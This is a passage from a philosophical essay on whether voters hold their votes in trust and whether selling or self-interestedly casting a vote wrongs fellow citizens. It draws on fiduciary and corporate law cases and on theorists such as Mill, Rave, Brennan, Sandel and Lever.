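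Virtual representation is a good warning, but the doctrine was objectionable mainly because it served as an excuse for denying the vote to people who could have used it. Foley's trust gives nobody an excuse to keep a competent adult from voting, and it adds a duty toward people who can't vote under any system, such as those not yet born. Rave concedes that children may be a special case, although he adds that their parents usually represent them, which isn't true of future generations because they have no parents at the polls.

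His argument about winners and losers is also weaker than it looks. Trustees often have several beneficiaries whose interests conflict. A man might leave a fund that pays an income to his widow for life and then goes to his children. Safe bonds would suit the widow, and shares that grow slowly might suit the children. Whatever the trustee chooses will disappoint someone, but she can still be loyal to both sides if she weighs their interests fairly. Likewise, a citizen who votes for a tax that costs her neighbour money may be overruling his wishes, but she isn't ignoring his interests if she has honestly considered whether the tax is fair to him.

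Rave's remaining objection is that nobody appointed the voter to act for her neighbour, and that she may count her own interests along with his. Trust law allows a trustee to be a beneficiary too, but it can't easily accommodate a trust in which every adult is both. A trustee's main job is ordinarily to look after someone else, whereas voters mostly look after a common concern, so the law of partners and shareholders may fit them better.

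### What a majority owes a minority

Rave takes his alternative from that part of the law. When investors join a business, they could insist that every decision be unanimous, but then any one of them could hold out until the rest paid him off. Majority rule prevents this but lets the majority exploit the rest, so courts make majorities treat minorities fairly. A majority shareholder who forces the others to sell their shares in a merger must pay a fair price. Bondholders who vote to let a struggling debtor pay less must act in good faith toward the bondholders who voted against it. A majority of the owners above an oil reservoir may force the rest into joint drilling, but only if they share the proceeds equitably. Judges sometimes call these duties "fiduciary" too. Rave thinks this is confusing, because one owner owes them to another and no one is anyone's agent.

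Rave thinks citizens who make law by initiative need a similar restraint. In a legislature, a minority can hope that representatives will consider the whole public, that a second chamber or a veto will block a bill, and that argument will change some minds. It can also trade its support on other bills for help on the one it cares about most. An initiative is a single vote by secret ballot, so these protections are mostly missing. Vote trading bears on vote selling because Rave counts some exchanges of votes as a protection for minorities. But legislators who trade votes receive votes on other public questions, not money.

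Rave arranges the possible duties of a majority into four grades:

- **No duty.** Each voter may act in her own interest, whatever the consequences for others.
- **Kaldor-Hicks-style duty.** Voters must act in the best interests of the group as a whole, however the benefits and burdens fall. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do.
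- **Pareto-style duty.** Voters may act in their own interest but must not harm the minority. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.
- **True loyalty.** The majority must put the minority's interests above its own and act for the minority's exclusive benefit.

Suppose a town of 100 voters holds a referendum on a bypass. Quieter streets would be worth 10 dollars to each of 60 voters, while the other 40, who live near the new road, would lose 20 dollars each. The winners would gain 600 dollars and the losers would lose 800, leaving the town 200 dollars worse off. If a different route cut each loss to 12 dollars, the losses would total 480 dollars and the town would gain 120. Each winner could then pay 8 dollars to compensate the losers in full and still be 2 dollars better off.

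| Grade of duty | Losers lose 20 dollars each | Losers lose 12 dollars each | Losers lose 12 dollars each and winners repay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Kaldor-Hicks-style | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pareto-style | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| True loyalty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the winners keep the gain |

Even fully compensating the 40 losers wouldn't satisfy a duty of true loyalty, because they would only end up where they started and the 60 winners would still be building the road for themselves. Rave asks why anyone would hold a vote if the winners had to do what the losers wanted. He finds hardly any examples of such a duty in private law. The nearest is *Gambotto v. WCP Ltd.*, an Australian case in which majority shareholders could not buy out the minority, even at a premium, unless this would save the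 company from significant harm.

The other grades do not simply run from less to more demanding. If a measure costs the 60 one dollar each and gives the 40 20 dollars each, the town gains 740 dollars. A Kaldor-Hicks-style duty requires the 60 to vote for it against their own interest. A Pareto-style duty lets them vote it down, as long as failing to help someone doesn't count as harming him. Rave cites a Delaware case with this pattern, in which a controlling shareholder refused to sell to an outside bidder who offered the minority two dollars more per share. The court held that the shareholder had no duty to help the sale along.

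American courts mostly stay between the extremes. In *Wilkes v. Springside Nursing Home*, a Massachusetts case, the majority shareholders stopped a fellow owner's salary after a personal falling-out. The company paid out all its profits as salaries, so he got nothing from his shares. The court said the majority could hurt him only for a legitimate business purpose that it couldn't practicably achieve in a less harmful way. This is close to a Kaldor-Hicks-style duty. A New York court came closer to a Pareto-style duty in *In re Kemp & Beatley*, where it asked whether the majority had defeated the minority's reasonable expectations. Shareholders in any American company must also get their proportional share of any profits it distributes.

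A strict Pareto-style duty would rule out much of ordinary politics. Rave observes that high tax rates on the rich could greatly benefit the public but would still harm a minority. Such a duty also needs a baseline for what counts as harm. In *Schuette* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld a Michigan initiative that banned racial preferences in public education. The plurality thought the voters had withdrawn a special favour, while Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought they had taken something from a minority and made it hard to win back. Rave places voters' duty somewhere between the Kaldor-Hicks and Pareto styles. He wants courts to examine initiatives for exploitation after the vote, but he does not want anyone to sue individual voters for damages.

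His duties explain part of Carl's complaint in Mankiw's example. The project costs more than it is worth, so a Kaldor-Hicks-style duty forbids Andy and Ben to pass it, whether Andy gets Ben's vote with money or a speech. Now suppose the project is worth 11 dollars to Andy. He pays his 3-dollar tax, gives Ben 4 dollars for his vote, and gives Carl 3 dollars to cover Carl's tax. Andy and Ben each end up 1 dollar better off, and Carl loses nothing. The result passes both the Kaldor-Hicks and Pareto tests, even though Ben sold his vote.

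A believer in the trust view would still object to what Ben did. Rave could object too if he emphasised his claim that corporate law requires a majority to vote in pursuit of "a good-faith conception of the collective good." Ben had no such conception, since he voted for the project to get 4 dollars. But this duty forbids the sale only if it covers a voter's reasons as well as the result, and a duty that covers reasons starts to resemble the trust that Rave rejected.

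### When shareholders sell their votes

Courts have had to decide whether shareholders may sell their votes. They start by giving shareholders wide freedom in how they vote. Rave quotes a 1947 Delaware decision about the Ringling circus company that allowed shareholders to vote for "personal profit" or even from "whims or caprice." But in older American cases, courts treated selling a shareholder's vote as a wrong to the other shareholders, reasoning that each shareholder was entitled to have the others vote on their own judgment. Upright seems to have a very similar claim against Seller in the camping example.

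Delaware dropped its automatic ban on shareholder vote buying in *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982). An airline wanted to reorganise, and a large shareholder could block the plan. The airline lent the shareholder money on favourable terms, and the shareholder dropped its opposition. The court accepted that this was vote buying but held that vote buying is not always illegal. It is still illegal if its purpose is to defraud the other shareholders or deprive them of their say, and a court should also check that the deal was fair. The airline had told its independent shareholders about the loan, and they had approved it.

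The decision is a problem for the view that people with power over others may never sell its use. A blocking shareholder has such power, and the court let it take something in return for its vote. Someone who wants to defend the trust argument without limiting it to political power could reply that people subject to a power can sometimes agree to its sale. This reply fits the case well, because the independent shareholders knew about the loan and could have voted it down.

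Political votes rarely come with those safeguards. Residents of a county don't get to approve a secret payment of 50 dollars to a neighbour, and children and future generations could never approve it. Rave notes that people also agree far more about the purpose of a business than about the public interest. A judge can often tell whether a corporate deal left the other shareholders poorer, but would find it much harder to tell whether a bought election left the public worse off. So *Schreiber* gives little support for legalising the sale of political votes, though it does suggest that the old corporate ban protected the other shareholders and was not simply part of what it means to have a vote.

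### Doubts about using fiduciary law in politics

Some scholars think the comparison with private law is a mistake even for officials. In *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, Bray and Miller (2020) criticise the idea that the United States Constitution imposes fiduciary duties on the President and others. They accept that philosophers from Plato to Locke described government as a kind of trust, but they read this as a metaphor that offers moral guidance, not a source of duties that courts can enforce. Plato's "guardian," for instance, translates a common Greek word that Homer used for sentries, although Greek had a more technical word for a joint trustee. They also argue that no general fiduciary law existed in 1789, when trusts, agency and other arrangements each had separate rules and remedies.

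This is a strong objection to a judge finding fiduciary law in the Constitution. It does little to weaken Mill's argument, because he was giving moral guidance, but his followers still have to explain why the rule against profiting should apply to voters.

In *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (2024), Kate Jackson worries about who would define the public's interests. She says that a private fiduciary serves identifiable people whose interests can be stated objectively, while an official serves a divided public. If courts enforced fiduciary duties against officials, judges could substitute their own views for those of elected governments. She imagines a court striking down a climate law because the legislators had paid too little attention to research by fossil fuel companies. If private law is to serve as a model at all, she prefers company law, which leaves most judgments about the group's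 interests to elections. The blog post *Fiduciary Creep* (2020) similarly criticizes scholars for forcing complicated public institutions into a two-party model.

Jackson's concern applies even more strongly to voters, whose job includes deciding what the public interest is. But it applies much less to selling a vote than to voting badly. A judge needs some view of what was good for the boy to decide whether the aunt invested wisely, but needs only evidence of the payment to decide whether she took 500 dollars from a broker. Jackson grants that rules against self-dealing suit public and private officials equally well, so a sceptic about fiduciary government could still accept a narrow duty not to sell public decisions.

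Defenders of the comparison can also reply, as Leib and Galoob do in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), that differences between private and public law are a problem only for theories that argue by analogy from private fiduciaries. One could instead start, as Mill did, from how people with power over others ought to use it, and then ask who has such power. In *Fiduciary Principles and the Jury* (2014), Leib, Serota and David Ponet extend fiduciary principles to public officials and jurors. Jurors are a helpful comparison because, like voters, they are unelected ordinary citizens. But a court can excuse a juror with a personal stake in the case, while no election could work if officials excused every voter with a stake in the result.

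Williams (2020), in *Leaders Are Not Fiduciaries*, doubts that the law holds even government officials to a real fiduciary standard. Bribery is at least a partial exception. Davis (2014), in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government*, also criticizes the comparison but notes that federal courts often use fiduciary language when they try officials for depriving citizens of "honest services." In these cases they have held that elected officials generally owe a fiduciary duty to the electorate. A county commissioner who takes money for his vote on a contract may therefore be guilty of betraying the county's voters. The doctrine doesn't impose a similar duty on the voters themselves. A voter who sells her ballot for 50 dollars also commits a crime, but a prosecutor can convict her under statutes that ban vote buying without showing that she was anybody's trustee.

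## How selling a vote would breach the trust

Even if Mill is right that a voter holds her vote in trust, at least in the moral sense, it isn't obvious what she does wrong by taking the 50 dollars. The wrong might be that she profits from her position, stops judging for herself, puts a price on a duty that shouldn't have one, or makes a private bargain when she should be discussing the choice with her fellow citizens. An ordinary bribe is wrong under all four explanations, but other payments are wrong under some and not others, such as a payment to a voter who was already going to choose the buyer's candidate.

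All four would apply even in a market that kept the rich from buying up political power. *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (Archer, Engelen and Ivanković, 2017) discusses the philosopher James Stacey Taylor's attempt to design such a market, though Taylor does not defend vote markets. Buyers would have to pay voters in proportion to the voters' wealth, perhaps $1 to a poor voter, $50 to a middle-class voter and $10,000 to a rich one, and buy from each class in proportion to its size. Archer and colleagues argue that the rich would still dominate unless the restrictions were so heavy that the market lost its supposed benefits.

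### Profit from the office

The no-profit rule is the simplest explanation of why selling a vote would breach the trust. The aunt is not allowed to keep the broker's 500 dollars, even if the boy's savings do well. Perhaps a voter is not allowed to keep the buyer's 50 dollars either.

The classic case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease was about to expire, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused because he doubted he could enforce a lease against a child. The trustee then took the new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, made him hand it over along with the profits. King admitted that this seemed hard, since anyone else could have taken the lease. But he thought if trustees could keep a lease whenever a landlord refused the beneficiary, few beneficiaries would get their leases renewed.

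In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the House of Lords applied the rule to two men whose actions had benefited a family trust. The trust owned a minority of the shares in a company that was doing poorly. The trust's solicitor and one of the beneficiaries bought most of the other shares with their own money and reorganised the company. They made a large profit, and so did the trust. By three votes to two, the Lords made the men give up their profit because they had used information and opportunities that came to them while acting for the trust.

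If voters are under the same rule, a voter who sells does wrong even when she votes well and nobody loses by it. The buyer pays her only because she has a vote, and she holds it for the public's sake. But Lord King's reasoning shows why judges need a strict rule without showing that every trustee who profits is disloyal. A trustee who did his best to renew the child's lease before taking it himself hasn't obviously betrayed anyone. The rule may be mainly a precaution against temptation, since a court can't tell how hard he tried.

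The legal remedy also suggests that the wrong involves more than the profit. A court makes a trustee hand her profit to the beneficiary, so a voter might try to make amends by paying the 50 dollars she got for her vote into the county treasury. She would have no profit left, but she would still have voted for a candidate she thought was worse for the county.

### Surrendered judgment

A voter who sells his vote deprives the public of his judgment, which the treasury can't get back. A trustee has discretion so that she will use it. Trust law lets her take advice, but it generally forbids her to promise in advance how she will decide. In Mill's view, a voter likewise owes the public his conscientious opinion, which he can't give if he has agreed to follow someone else's.

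The political theorist Umbers (2017) argues in *The Institutions of Democracy* that vote buying fails to respect people as autonomous, which he thinks means having proper regard for their ability to recognise and respond to reasons. In his example, Dominic, Matthew and Jane own a business together and must vote on what to do. Jane argues against one option because it would wrongfully harm an outsider, John, but Dominic gives her argument no weight because Matthew has paid him 100 dollars to ignore whatever she says. Citizens can't expect every political decision to go their way, but Umbers thinks they can expect decisions to be made through procedures that respect them as autonomous.

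Umbers directs this argument at buyers and takes no position on sellers. He points out that the reason it is wrong to buy a slave may not explain why it is wrong to sell oneself into slavery. In his example, however, the seller, Dominic, is the one who ignores Jane. He owed her a hearing as a fellow owner, but took money instead of giving her one. So the argument seems to apply to the seller at least as well as to the buyer.

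The view that the vote is a trust also counts against Freiman's defence of selling by voters who don't care who wins. He says such a voter will be equally satisfied with any result, so the election still reflects her preferences after she sells. But if the vote is a trust, her satisfaction isn't what matters most. An aunt investing money she holds in trust for her nephew may have no preference between two funds, but she isn't free to let a broker pay her for the choice, because one fund may still be better for the boy.

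When many people give up their judgment by selling their votes, they can all end up worse off. Umbers reports an argument for this by Michael and Levis Kochin. Suppose a measure would cost each resident of a town 100 dollars, and a company that would profit from it offers each of them 20 dollars for a vote in favour. A resident can be almost certain that her own vote won't decide the result. If the measure is going to pass anyway, selling cuts her loss from 100 dollars to 80. If it is going to fail anyway, selling earns her 20 dollars. She is 20 dollars better off selling in either case, but if everyone sells, the measure passes and each of them loses 80 dollars. If they had voted on whether the measure was good for the town, they would have lost nothing.

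Unlike the no-profit rule, this explanation also covers votes that people give away. A woman who lets her husband fill in her ballot because he insists makes no profit, but she has still handed over a decision that the public left to her. But a voter who follows a friend's advice because the friend knows county finances well is using her own judgment, like an aunt who follows an adviser after checking his record.

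### A duty as a commodity

Sandel's comparison with jury duty suggests that selling a vote could be wrong even if the seller profits little and judges well. In the passage Freiman quotes, Sandel says that people who outsource civic duties demean them and value them "in the wrong way." A juror who hired a substitute might find someone more careful than herself, and the defendant might be better off. Sandel would still object, because the juror would be treating a duty she owes her fellow citizens as a chore she can pay to avoid. He wants citizens to feel a moral bond with their community and be willing to sacrifice some of their own interests for it.

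The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin calls a right market-inalienable if its holder may not sell it, even though the holder might lose it or transfer it in some other way (Jeffers, 2022, *Impartiality and democracy*). Parents' rights over their children are an example. Society gives parents these rights so that they can bring up children, jurors votes so that they can do justice, and citizens votes so that they can govern themselves together. According to this argument, selling any of these defeats the purpose for which it was given.

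This is close to the trust view, because both start from the reason people have a power. But payment doesn't always defeat a purpose. Nurses, for example, can care well for the sick while earning a salary. So Radin's argument needs a further reason to think that a paid voter can't govern well. Sandel's example of finding a substitute also fits only a voter who hands over her ballot, not one who marks it herself for money.

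Sandel can reply that a paid vote expresses the wrong attitude, no matter who marks the ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, in which society determines what voting expresses, so selling a vote may signal disrespect to other people. But social meanings change, and if people came to think of selling a vote as they now think of selling an hour's work, the insult would presumably disappear. A person with power over others would still owe them a decision made for their sake. The commodity objection therefore probably describes how people feel about a breach of trust better than it explains why selling a vote is one.

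### Bargaining instead of deliberating

Debra Satz, another philosopher who writes about the limits of markets, thinks citizens should vote only after deliberating together about the common good. In a passage quoted by Freiman, she calls votes "acts of political co-deliberation" and complains that a vote market treats citizens as consumers.

Satz's view helps explain why Andy may win Ben over with a speech but not with 4 dollars. A speech gives Ben a reason to think the project is good, and Carl can listen and reply. The 4 dollars gives Ben no such reason, and Carl can counter it only by offering 5. Similarly, trust law normally requires co-trustees to decide together, so a trustee who settled the matter privately with an outsider would be shutting the others out.

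However, Satz's view is both too broad and too narrow to explain what is wrong with selling a vote. It also applies to the many unpaid voters who never discuss an election with anyone, and it doesn't apply to every seller. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes, a voter could deliberate carefully with her neighbours, decide what would be best for everyone, and then sell a vote for that outcome.

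Jeffers makes a related objection to vote-credit systems, a form of political exchange in which nobody pays cash. Each voter receives a fixed number of credits to spread over several questions. Under quadratic voting, for instance, casting one vote on a question takes one credit, two votes take four and three take nine. Voters can therefore give up influence on questions they care little about and gain it on others. Jeffers thinks these systems escape the usual objections to vote selling, because nobody can turn political influence into money. He worries, however, that they would weaken disinterested voters, who may have an opinion on a question but no strong stake in it through their finances, family, health or deepest beliefs.

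His example is a tax on electronic cigarettes, one of ten proposals on a ballot. Each voter has ten credits, and each credit counts as one vote. Suppose that ten of 100 voters smoke or sell the product and strongly oppose the tax, while the other 90 have little at stake and favour it by 60 to 30. If everyone has one vote on each proposal, the tax passes by 60 to 40. With credits, the ten opponents might spend five each on this proposal, while the others might spend an average of half a credit because they care more about other proposals. The tax would then lose by 65 to 30.

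Jeffers thinks the public would lose something valuable, because disinterested voters notice small harms that are spread over many people, such as the nuisance of second-hand vapour. They are also more receptive to appeals on behalf of children, prisoners and future generations, who have no credits of their own to trade. And people who draft proposals have to moderate them to win these voters over. Jeffers accepts that elections should represent private interests and that people with a stake in a question often know more about it, so he doesn't want every voter to be as impartial as a juror.

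His objection seems to apply even more strongly to cash sales. People with little at stake would usually sell most cheaply, and their votes would serve a buyer who does have a stake. So a market would remove the votes that Jeffers most wants to keep. But the damage depends on how many people sell, so his argument works better as an objection to a large market in votes than to one voter's sale in Dodge County.

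### Five sales

Five cases show where the explanations disagree. In each of them, the voter receives 50 dollars from a private buyer.

| What the voter does | Profit from the office | Surrendered judgment | Duty as a commodity | Bargaining instead of deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for a candidate she opposes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Votes for the candidate she already judged best | Wrong | Wrong only if she has given up her freedom to change her mind | Wrong | Not wrong if she deliberated first |
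| Votes for a candidate she opposes and gives the money to charity | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, though less clearly | Wrong |
| Turns out and votes as she likes | Wrong unless the public authorised the payment | Not wrong | Unclear | Not wrong |
| Votes as directed for a buyer who seeks the common good | Wrong | Wrong unless she has good reason to trust his advice | Wrong | Wrong unless she deliberated first |

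Giving the money to charity makes little difference to the breach. A trustee who took a bribe couldn't excuse herself by giving it to a food bank, because she had no right to decide where it went. A voter who gives the money away may show that she isn't greedy, so Sandel's objection applies less clearly, but she has still voted for someone she thinks is the worse candidate.

A voter who takes money to vote for the candidate she already prefers is harder to judge. Suppose she learns on the eve of the election that her candidate has been stealing from the county. If she had taken no money, she would simply change her vote. If she now feels bound by the deal, she gave up part of her judgment when she made it, and that would be true even if she had never heard the news. But if the buyer gives her 50 dollars with no conditions after hearing whom she supports, she has given up none of her judgment.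 Only the no-profit rule and the commodity objection still apply.

Paying someone just to turn out leaves the choice of candidate to the voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who thinks turnout is too low and pays a well-informed person to vote her conscience. This doesn't seem to wrong anyone, but the Voting Rights Act forbids paying people to vote in American federal elections, even if they may choose any candidate. The ban is sensible because a party could otherwise buy a result without telling anyone how to vote, by paying for turnout only in neighbourhoods where it is popular.

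A buyer's concern for the public good doesn't excuse the seller. He may have excellent reasons for preferring one candidate, but if he explains them and she finds them convincing, she can vote on them and he has no need to pay her. If she votes as he says because of the 50 dollars, she would presumably have done the same for a buyer with worse motives who offered as much.

Surrendered judgment fits these cases best of the four explanations. On this explanation, taking a bribe to back a worse candidate is a clear betrayal, whatever happens to the money, while taking a payment to turn out is harmless in itself. It also explains why the voter paid to do what she already intended seems to do something less serious.

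### Brennan's defence of selling

Jason Brennan defends some vote selling in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). He holds that people should vote only for candidates or policies they "justifiedly expect to promote the common good," and otherwise abstain. A voter who meets this condition may take money for her vote. If she doesn't meet it, she does wrong by how she votes, whether or not anyone pays her. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that someone who pays indifferent people to vote for women's rights may be doing a small public service.

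Jeffers considers this a modest defence because the seller must meet such a high standard. He compares it to expecting a bartender to serve drinks only when they will clearly benefit the customer. Probably few of the Dodge County sales met Brennan's standard, but if even one sale could meet it, selling a vote isn't always wrong.

Brennan's condition defeats Satz's explanation, at least as an objection to all sales, since a paid voter can deliberate with others and vote for the common good. Whether it also defeats the objection about surrendered judgment depends on who must have the justified belief. In Jeffers's account of Brennan, the voter must have it. A later discussion that shares Brennan's title, *The Ethics of Voting*, describes a "restricted" defence of vote markets in which the buyer must have it. A seller could then vote without good reasons of her own, as long as the buyer's belief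 was justified, and she would still be surrendering her judgment. If she must have good reasons herself, she keeps her judgment unless the deal stops her from changing her mind.

Sandel's objection still holds in principle, because he never claimed that demeaning a duty must lead to a bad result. But it depends on the contested claim about what a sale expresses, and Umbers notes that Brennan and his co-author Peter Jaworski are sceptical of all such arguments.

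The no-profit rule is the hardest for Brennan to answer. The trust in *Boardman v Phipps* made money, but the House of Lords still made the men who had acted for it give up their own profit. So Brennan can't answer the rule by showing that the public benefits from a sale. He has to deny that it applies to voters, and he could fairly say that it is only a precaution for people who manage other people's property.

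However, voters also have good reason to take the precaution of refusing any payment that depends on how they vote. Brennan requires the seller to have a justified belief, and a payment makes it harder for her to have one. Jeffers points out that people with a stake in a question are more prone to motivated reasoning, in which they look for evidence that suits them. A voter who hears about the 50 dollars before she has made up her mind may come to find the buyer's candidate impressive and not know whether she would have thought so without the money. Her neighbours have even less chance of knowing.

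But this reason is weaker than the one against voting for a candidate she opposes. A voter who was certain of her choice before anyone approached her, and who remains free to change it, is more like a trustee who accepts an improper gift than one who betrays a beneficiary. To call her sale a serious wrong, defenders of the trust argument would have to show that the no-profit rule is more than a precaution, and neither of the two cases shows that.

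Even a clear breach may not be wrong all things considered. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a poor person may sell her vote permissibly, appealing to an agent-relative prerogative, a permission to give one's own needs extra weight. Trust law is stricter, and would require the aunt to repay the boy's savings if she spent them on her own food. But a single vote is a very small share of power, and it seems harsh to say that a hungry person must protect it however great her need.

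### Why jurors may be paid

Anyone who says that a trustee may not profit from her position has to explain why so many trustees and officials are paid. County commissioners draw salaries, professional trustees charge fees, and federal courts in the United States pay jurors 50 dollars a day. If a juror may take 50 dollars, it may seem unfair to blame a voter for selling her vote for the same amount.

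The court pays the juror for her time, and she gets the same 50 dollars whether she votes to convict or to acquit. If the defendant's brother gave her 50 dollars to acquit, he would be paying for her vote, which would be a bribe. Trust law makes a similar distinction. A trustee may charge for her work if the trust document, the beneficiaries or a court allows it. In *Boardman v Phipps*, the House of Lords made the men give up their profit but allowed them generous payment for their work.

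The pay is proper only if the public authorizes it and it doesn't depend on the decision. Authority alone isn't enough, because a county council that offered 50 dollars to everyone who voted for the sitting councillors would be buying votes with public money. Pay from a private person is improper even if it comes with no conditions. If the defendant's brother gave every juror 50 dollars "for their trouble," the judge would be right to worry, because people often feel they owe something in return for a gift.

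A county could pay every voter 50 dollars for turning out without tempting anyone to breach a trust, because the payment, like a juror's fee, would give nobody a reason to prefer one candidate to another. But rewards that depend on the election result are common in politics. A candidate may promise a tax cut worth 50 dollars to a particular voter, and Sandel sees no difference in principle between such a promise and cash.

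## Whether voters may vote for their own interest

Suppose a homeowner votes for a county commissioner who promises to abolish a bus route she never uses. Her property tax will fall by 100 dollars a year, and neighbours who can't drive will struggle to get to work. Nobody paid her for her vote, but she voted only to save the 100 dollars. If voters hold their votes in trust, she has done wrong, because a trustee may not use what she holds only for her own benefit. But many people regard voting for one's own interest as a normal part of democracy. If they are right, step 2 of the trust argument looks false, at least for votes, and Mill can't rely on it to condemn selling them.

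Self-interested voting means voting for whatever one expects to be best for oneself, without payment from a buyer. A vote can benefit the voter without being self-interested. For example, a bus passenger may vote to keep her route because the town needs it, not because she uses it. The law allows people to vote for either reason, but that doesn't settle whether they act well in doing so.

### Why voters might owe the public their votes

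Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that citizens should express the general will when they vote, not their private wills. He thought they could do this without sacrificing themselves, because justice and interest would agree as long as citizens imposed on others only the limits they accepted for themselves.

In a summary of his book for the online magazine Berfrois, Jason Brennan writes that citizens must in general vote for the common good "rather than for narrow self-interest." His defence of some vote selling depends on this duty. He compares voters to the chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because he thinks people take on responsibilities when they vote, just as the chair does on taking office.

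Brennan doesn't require voters to know what the common good is. According to a review of his book, also titled *The Ethics of Voting*, he lists seven theories of it. The reviewer complains that none of them seems to count what people want as part of the common good. If what people want does count, the homeowner's wish for lower taxes has some weight, but so does the passengers' wish for a bus, which she ignored.

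In *Voting as a Duty of Common Pursuit*, Maskivker explains how a voter can have a serious duty even though her vote almost certainly won't decide the election. Under Mill's sole-voter rule, the voter imagines a power she doesn't have, whereas Maskivker considers what voters do together. She adapts an example in which many people each pour one drop of toxic waste into a river, intending to wipe out the community that depends on it. No single drop makes a noticeable difference, but everyone who pours one does wrong by willingly joining in. Similarly, she argues, a careful vote is valuable because many careful voters can produce fair government. She treats voting carefully as a duty to help others, which holds only when helping isn't too burdensome.

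In an evenly divided electorate of a million people, a single voter's chance of deciding the result is about 0.08 percent. If the homeowner lived in such a place, giving up her preferred candidate would cost her an expected 8 cents a year, so she could hardly complain that this is too demanding. However, anyone who adds up the effects of many votes should also add up their costs. If 10,000 poor tenants vote against a rent subsidy worth 1,000 dollars to each of them, and it fails because of their votes, together they lose 10 million dollars. Maskivker's argument therefore seems to support a stronger duty for comfortable voters than for voters in need.

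*On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) argues that voters have a duty of "decentration," the psychologist Jean Piaget's term for stepping back from one's own point of view. They should give priority to justice and well-being, and ask whether they could defend their choice from someone else's position. The homeowner probably couldn't defend hers if she imagined being unable to drive. The article gives two reasons why voters shouldn't just look after themselves and leave the election to balance everyone's demands. Some of the people whom a government affects have no vote, and majority rule is biased against minorities even when they can vote. Both groups depend on other voters to consider them.

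### Ties and second-best candidates

Lever (2016), in *Must We Vote for the Common Good?*, accepts that voters should consider the people who will have to live under the government they help to choose. But she denies that voters must base their vote on the common good alone.

Suppose a student thinks two candidates would be equally good for the country. Both have fair policies on university funding, but one candidate's policy would cost her less. Lever thinks she may vote for that candidate, since her only alternatives are to choose at random or stay at home.

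Mill could accept this without giving up the idea of a trust. If two funds were equally good for the boy, the aunt still couldn't choose the one whose broker paid her a fee. But the student gains as a member of the public for whom she holds her vote, not by taking a fee from an outsider. A trustee who is also a beneficiary may gain in the same way.

Lever also argues that voters may sometimes "satisfice," or choose something good enough when something better is available. Her earlier example of the massacre abroad had this form, and she now adds one with lower stakes. A beautiful archaeological site in a poor country is in danger, and saving it would be expensive. The candidate who would do most for the voter's fellow citizens doesn't want to pay for it, but a second good candidate does. Lever thinks the voter may choose the second candidate, because the two may differ little in what they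 would do for the common good, while the damage to the site could be permanent. She is less sure about cases where the second candidate would be much worse for the country.

This is a good objection to the claim that voters must always do what is best for their own country. But it does little to defend selfish voting, because the voter in the example is willing to pay taxes for something far away that she may never see. Lever herself distinguishes satisficing from pursuing one's own interest at other people's expense, as the homeowner did.

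Satisficing is harder to reconcile with a trust than tie-breaking is. Pension fund trustees couldn't ordinarily accept lower returns to preserve some ruins unless the fund's members or rules allowed it. But Lever suggests that citizens can show solidarity by letting each other follow their consciences in this way. If they would all agree to this, a voter who uses the permission is like a trustee whose beneficiaries have consented. Children and future citizens can't consent, however, so she would still have to consider whether she was being fair to them.

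Lever objects to Brennan's comparison with the Federal Reserve for the same reasons she gave against Mill's trust: voting isn't a special office, and one voter has little power. She adds that voters have to choose from candidates other people put forward, so they can't expect any candidate to be right about everything that matters to them. These points seem to justify giving voters more freedom than a central banker, who shouldn't consider her own mortgage at all when she sets interest rates. But they don't show that the homeowner may consider only her tax bill.

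### Adding up interests

Another defence of self-interested voting comes from Jeremy Bentham, a utilitarian who campaigned for the secret ballot. Theuns (2017), in *Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and the Secret Ballot*, distinguishes Bentham's argument about preventing intimidation from his argument about adding up preferences. On a simple version of the second argument, each vote records what would be good for the voter, and counting the votes shows what would be good for most people. A voter who ignores her own interest therefore makes the count a less reliable guide to the general good.

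One problem is that an ordinary vote doesn't show how much the voter has at stake. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) imagines a pub whose customers vote on three questions about one evening: whether to show football or golf on the television, whether to have an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. One third of the customers desperately want football, another third are strongly against the fee, and the last third are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds slightly prefer the opposite and win. If each customer loses 10 dollars' worth of enjoyment on the question she cares about and gains 1 dollar's worth on each of the other two, everyone ends up 8 dollars worse off, and nobody comes to the pub.

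The customers could avoid this by considering what mattered most to the others, or by changing the voting rule. Berndt Rasmussen defends a weighted majority rule, which gives people votes in proportion to their stakes. If each customer had ten votes on the question she cared about and one on each of the others, she would win on the question that mattered to her. Berndt Rasmussen shows that, with two options and the right weights, self-interested voters will choose the option that is better for the group, as long as everyone votes and knows her own interest. The result still holds if some vote for the common interest instead.

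Under this rule, selflessness can even be harmful. Suppose a measure would cost one person 100 dollars and give nine others 5 dollars each. The group would lose 55 dollars overall. The one person has 20 times as many votes as each of the others, so she can easily defeat the measure, but it passes if she votes for what everyone else wants.

But real elections give each voter one vote, however much she has at stake, and they leave some people out. In a 2006 referendum, about 53 percent of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a tax on driving into the inner city. Many commuters from the surrounding area thought they should have a say too, so 14 neighbouring municipalities held votes of their own. Berndt Rasmussen reports that about 60 percent of those votes were against the tax. If all the votes had been counted together, about 52.5 percent would have been against it. A city resident who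 voted purely for her own interest reported that interest accurately, but nobody in the city's referendum reported the commuters' interests.

Self-interested voting can therefore serve the public well when the voting rule is fair. When it isn't, voters have to give some weight to fairness themselves. Bentham's argument gives voters a reason to make their own interests known, but it doesn't excuse the homeowner for ignoring people who would lose far more than she would gain.

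### Voters with urgent claims

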